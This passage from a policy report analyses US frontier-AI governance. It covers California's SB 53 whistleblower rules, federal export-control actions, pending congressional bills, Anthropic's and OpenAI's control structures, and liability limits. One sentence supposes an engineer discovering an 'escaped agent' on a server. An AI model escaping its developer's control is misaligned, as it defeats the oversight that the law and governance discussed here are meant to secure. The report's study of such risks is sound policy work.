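Under SB 53, developers may not stop covered employees from reporting a danger to public health or safety, or a breach of the Act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger or breach exists, but doesn't have to be right. A company could not lawfully use a secret agreement, like the one OpenAI gave departing staff, to keep a covered employee from warning the authorities.

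The weak point of California's AI whistleblower protections is who they cover. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovered an escaped agent while repairing a server might not qualify, although people outside the safety team could easily be the first to notice one.

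Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but they can win only a court order and legal fees, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025). SB 53 offers no reward to employees who take a financial risk like Daniel Kokotajlo's at OpenAI, although the best evidence from older industries suggests that rewards help expose and deter fraud. Illinois will add its own whistleblower duties in January 2027.

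### Federal power without a federal law

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, not an AI law, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. This was the harshest step the US government has taken against an AI developer's products, and the models returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

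This resembles approval before sale, the safeguard that kept thalidomide off the American market. The government could stop the product without waiting for anyone to be harmed, and losing a top model for almost three weeks probably costs a developer far more than a $1 million fine. But a drug company knows which law it must satisfy and what it has to prove. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, The Information reported, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company or whether they are acting for safety reasons.

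The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the inquiry as part of a wider increase in official investigations of developers' security. The commission can demand documents and testimony, which makes it a better source of information than any of the state reporting rules. Its power to punish is weaker, because under its general authority it usually can't fine a company for a deceptive practice until the company has broken an earlier order. The company may therefore keep what it has already earned, as in the tobacco case.

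Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, and none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how much a developer would have to do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
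- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions.

The MONITOR Act would do most to reverse the burden of proof that Kehoe won for leaded petrol, which required critics to prove harm. Government evaluators could make the regulator less dependent on the company for data, provided they could choose what to examine.

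None of the three would override stronger state laws. But another draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). That could stop California from fixing the gaps in SB 53, just as its legislators are proposing independent oversight of developers. The California report criticised the same sequence in the history of tobacco.

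### Who controls Anthropic

Some developers have also tried to restrain themselves through their corporate structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people it affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

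Delaware law gives this duty little force. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and the law sets no fine for breaching it. A member of the public harmed by an Anthropic model could sue over the injury, but not over the company's failure to pursue its purpose. The duty mostly protects directors who choose to give up some profit, and does little to make them do so.

Anthropic therefore added a second layer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. They hold one of five classes of shares, only one of which is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The cover of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October sets out the powers of each class.

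| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

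Outside investors can't outvote the founders, so they can't easily force the company to cut safety spending to meet an earnings target. But founder control is a limited safeguard. Mark Zuckerberg has long had voting control of Meta, and that did not prevent the disputes over its research on teenagers.

The trust can replace most of the directors, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust formally outranks management. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. On that reading, they would have the final say, and many of them own shares in the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take control once enough founders have left, but sees it as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety.

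The trust does not appear to have publicly blocked any product or deal. Anthropic's chief executive announced the six-week training delay, and no public evidence shows that the trustees required it. The trustees may have influenced decisions in private, as a good board often does, but outsiders can't tell whether they have ever objected to one.

### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a company to raise money. When it planned to restructure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that the plan "is subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission, according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*. The restructuring went ahead that October, and the operating company became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

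The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can block a model's release or require changes to it, according to the statement Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings issued after her review. That gives the foundation more direct power over products than Anthropic's trust has. Public officials can also enforce a charity's mission, but not an ordinary benefit corporation's. However, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves.

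The committee is not known to have halted a release. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company also paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI announced both pauses, but it is not clear whether the committee ordered either.

A board's formal power may not be enough to control a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but keeping him out risked losing nearly all the company's staff.

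The same thing could happen at any developer whose staff own valuable shares and can move to a rival. But employees might instead support a board that wanted to stop a dangerous release, since they have made many of the public warnings about AI.

### Could a developer pay for a catastrophe?

Large developers could pay damages for most of the harm they might do. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz, enough to cover more than a hundred disasters at the $1 billion threshold in California's law. For an incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, the threat of damages should influence such a company much as liability theory predicts, provided the victim can prove who caused the harm.

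The argument fails for the catastrophes that developers say they fear most. Suppose an accident could cause $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution would cut its probability by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth up to $1 billion to the public. A company with only $131 billion to lose would save $131 million in expected damages, so liability alone would give it no reason to spend more than that. Its shareholders would also lose the value of the business in a bankruptcy, which makes the incentive stronger. But Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and its suppliers might claim part of what was left for the victims.

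Insurance alone would not close this gap, given Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers have limited capacity. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but not to show that they could pay for a catastrophe. Requiring, say, $10 billion of coverage might still be useful, because insurers would have a reason to inspect the developers they covered. But it would not make anyone pay the remaining $990 billion of a $1 trillion accident, so the case for preventing such accidents through rules gets stronger as the possible harm grows.

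Smaller developers may be unable to pay for the damage they cause. A start-up with $100 million could cause $1 billion of damage with a stolen or badly tested model, and the main duties in SB 53 would not apply to it until its revenue passed $500 million.

### The case against heavier rules

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, supports compulsory transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls disclosure the right starting point because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. SB 53's definitions support this argument. Its computing threshold misses capable models that developers train more efficiently, and within seven months of taking effect, its definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A detailed safety standard could have gone out of date just as quickly.

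The same evidence supports giving a regulator the power to update the rules, as New York has done. A government can also require a safety case, in which the developer must show that its model is acceptably safe, without specifying the method.

Delaying an AI system that helps doctors or speeds up research could lead to deaths, as slow drug approval can. Requiring approval for AI models would be easier to defend if the process were quick and applied only to the few most capable ones.

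Businesses also complain about having to follow different laws in different states. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and says they amount to a national standard in practice. The reporting burden also looks modest, because a developer can meet New York's transparency requirement with the document many companies already publish alongside a new model. Independent audits and pre-release approval would cost more, and the extra cost will be clearer once Illinois's audits begin.

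Heavier rules could help the biggest companies by keeping rivals out. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, by which time it was large enough to afford compliance. That could be a sincere response to a serious accident, a way to burden competitors or both. The California report warned against requirements that unfairly favour established companies. The $500 million revenue threshold partly prevents this, but it also gives small developers fewer duties, even if they are dangerous.

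Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer with state law. A rule that slows American developers might let companies in China take the lead, and those companies could be less careful. The RAISE Act applies to some of them, because it covers any model deployed or operated in New York, but no state can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Even Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" for the many models now freely available, and he has not called for a complete pause. Foreign competition is a better argument against a halt by American developers alone than against audits or incident reports, which take some of a developer's time but don't require it to stop.
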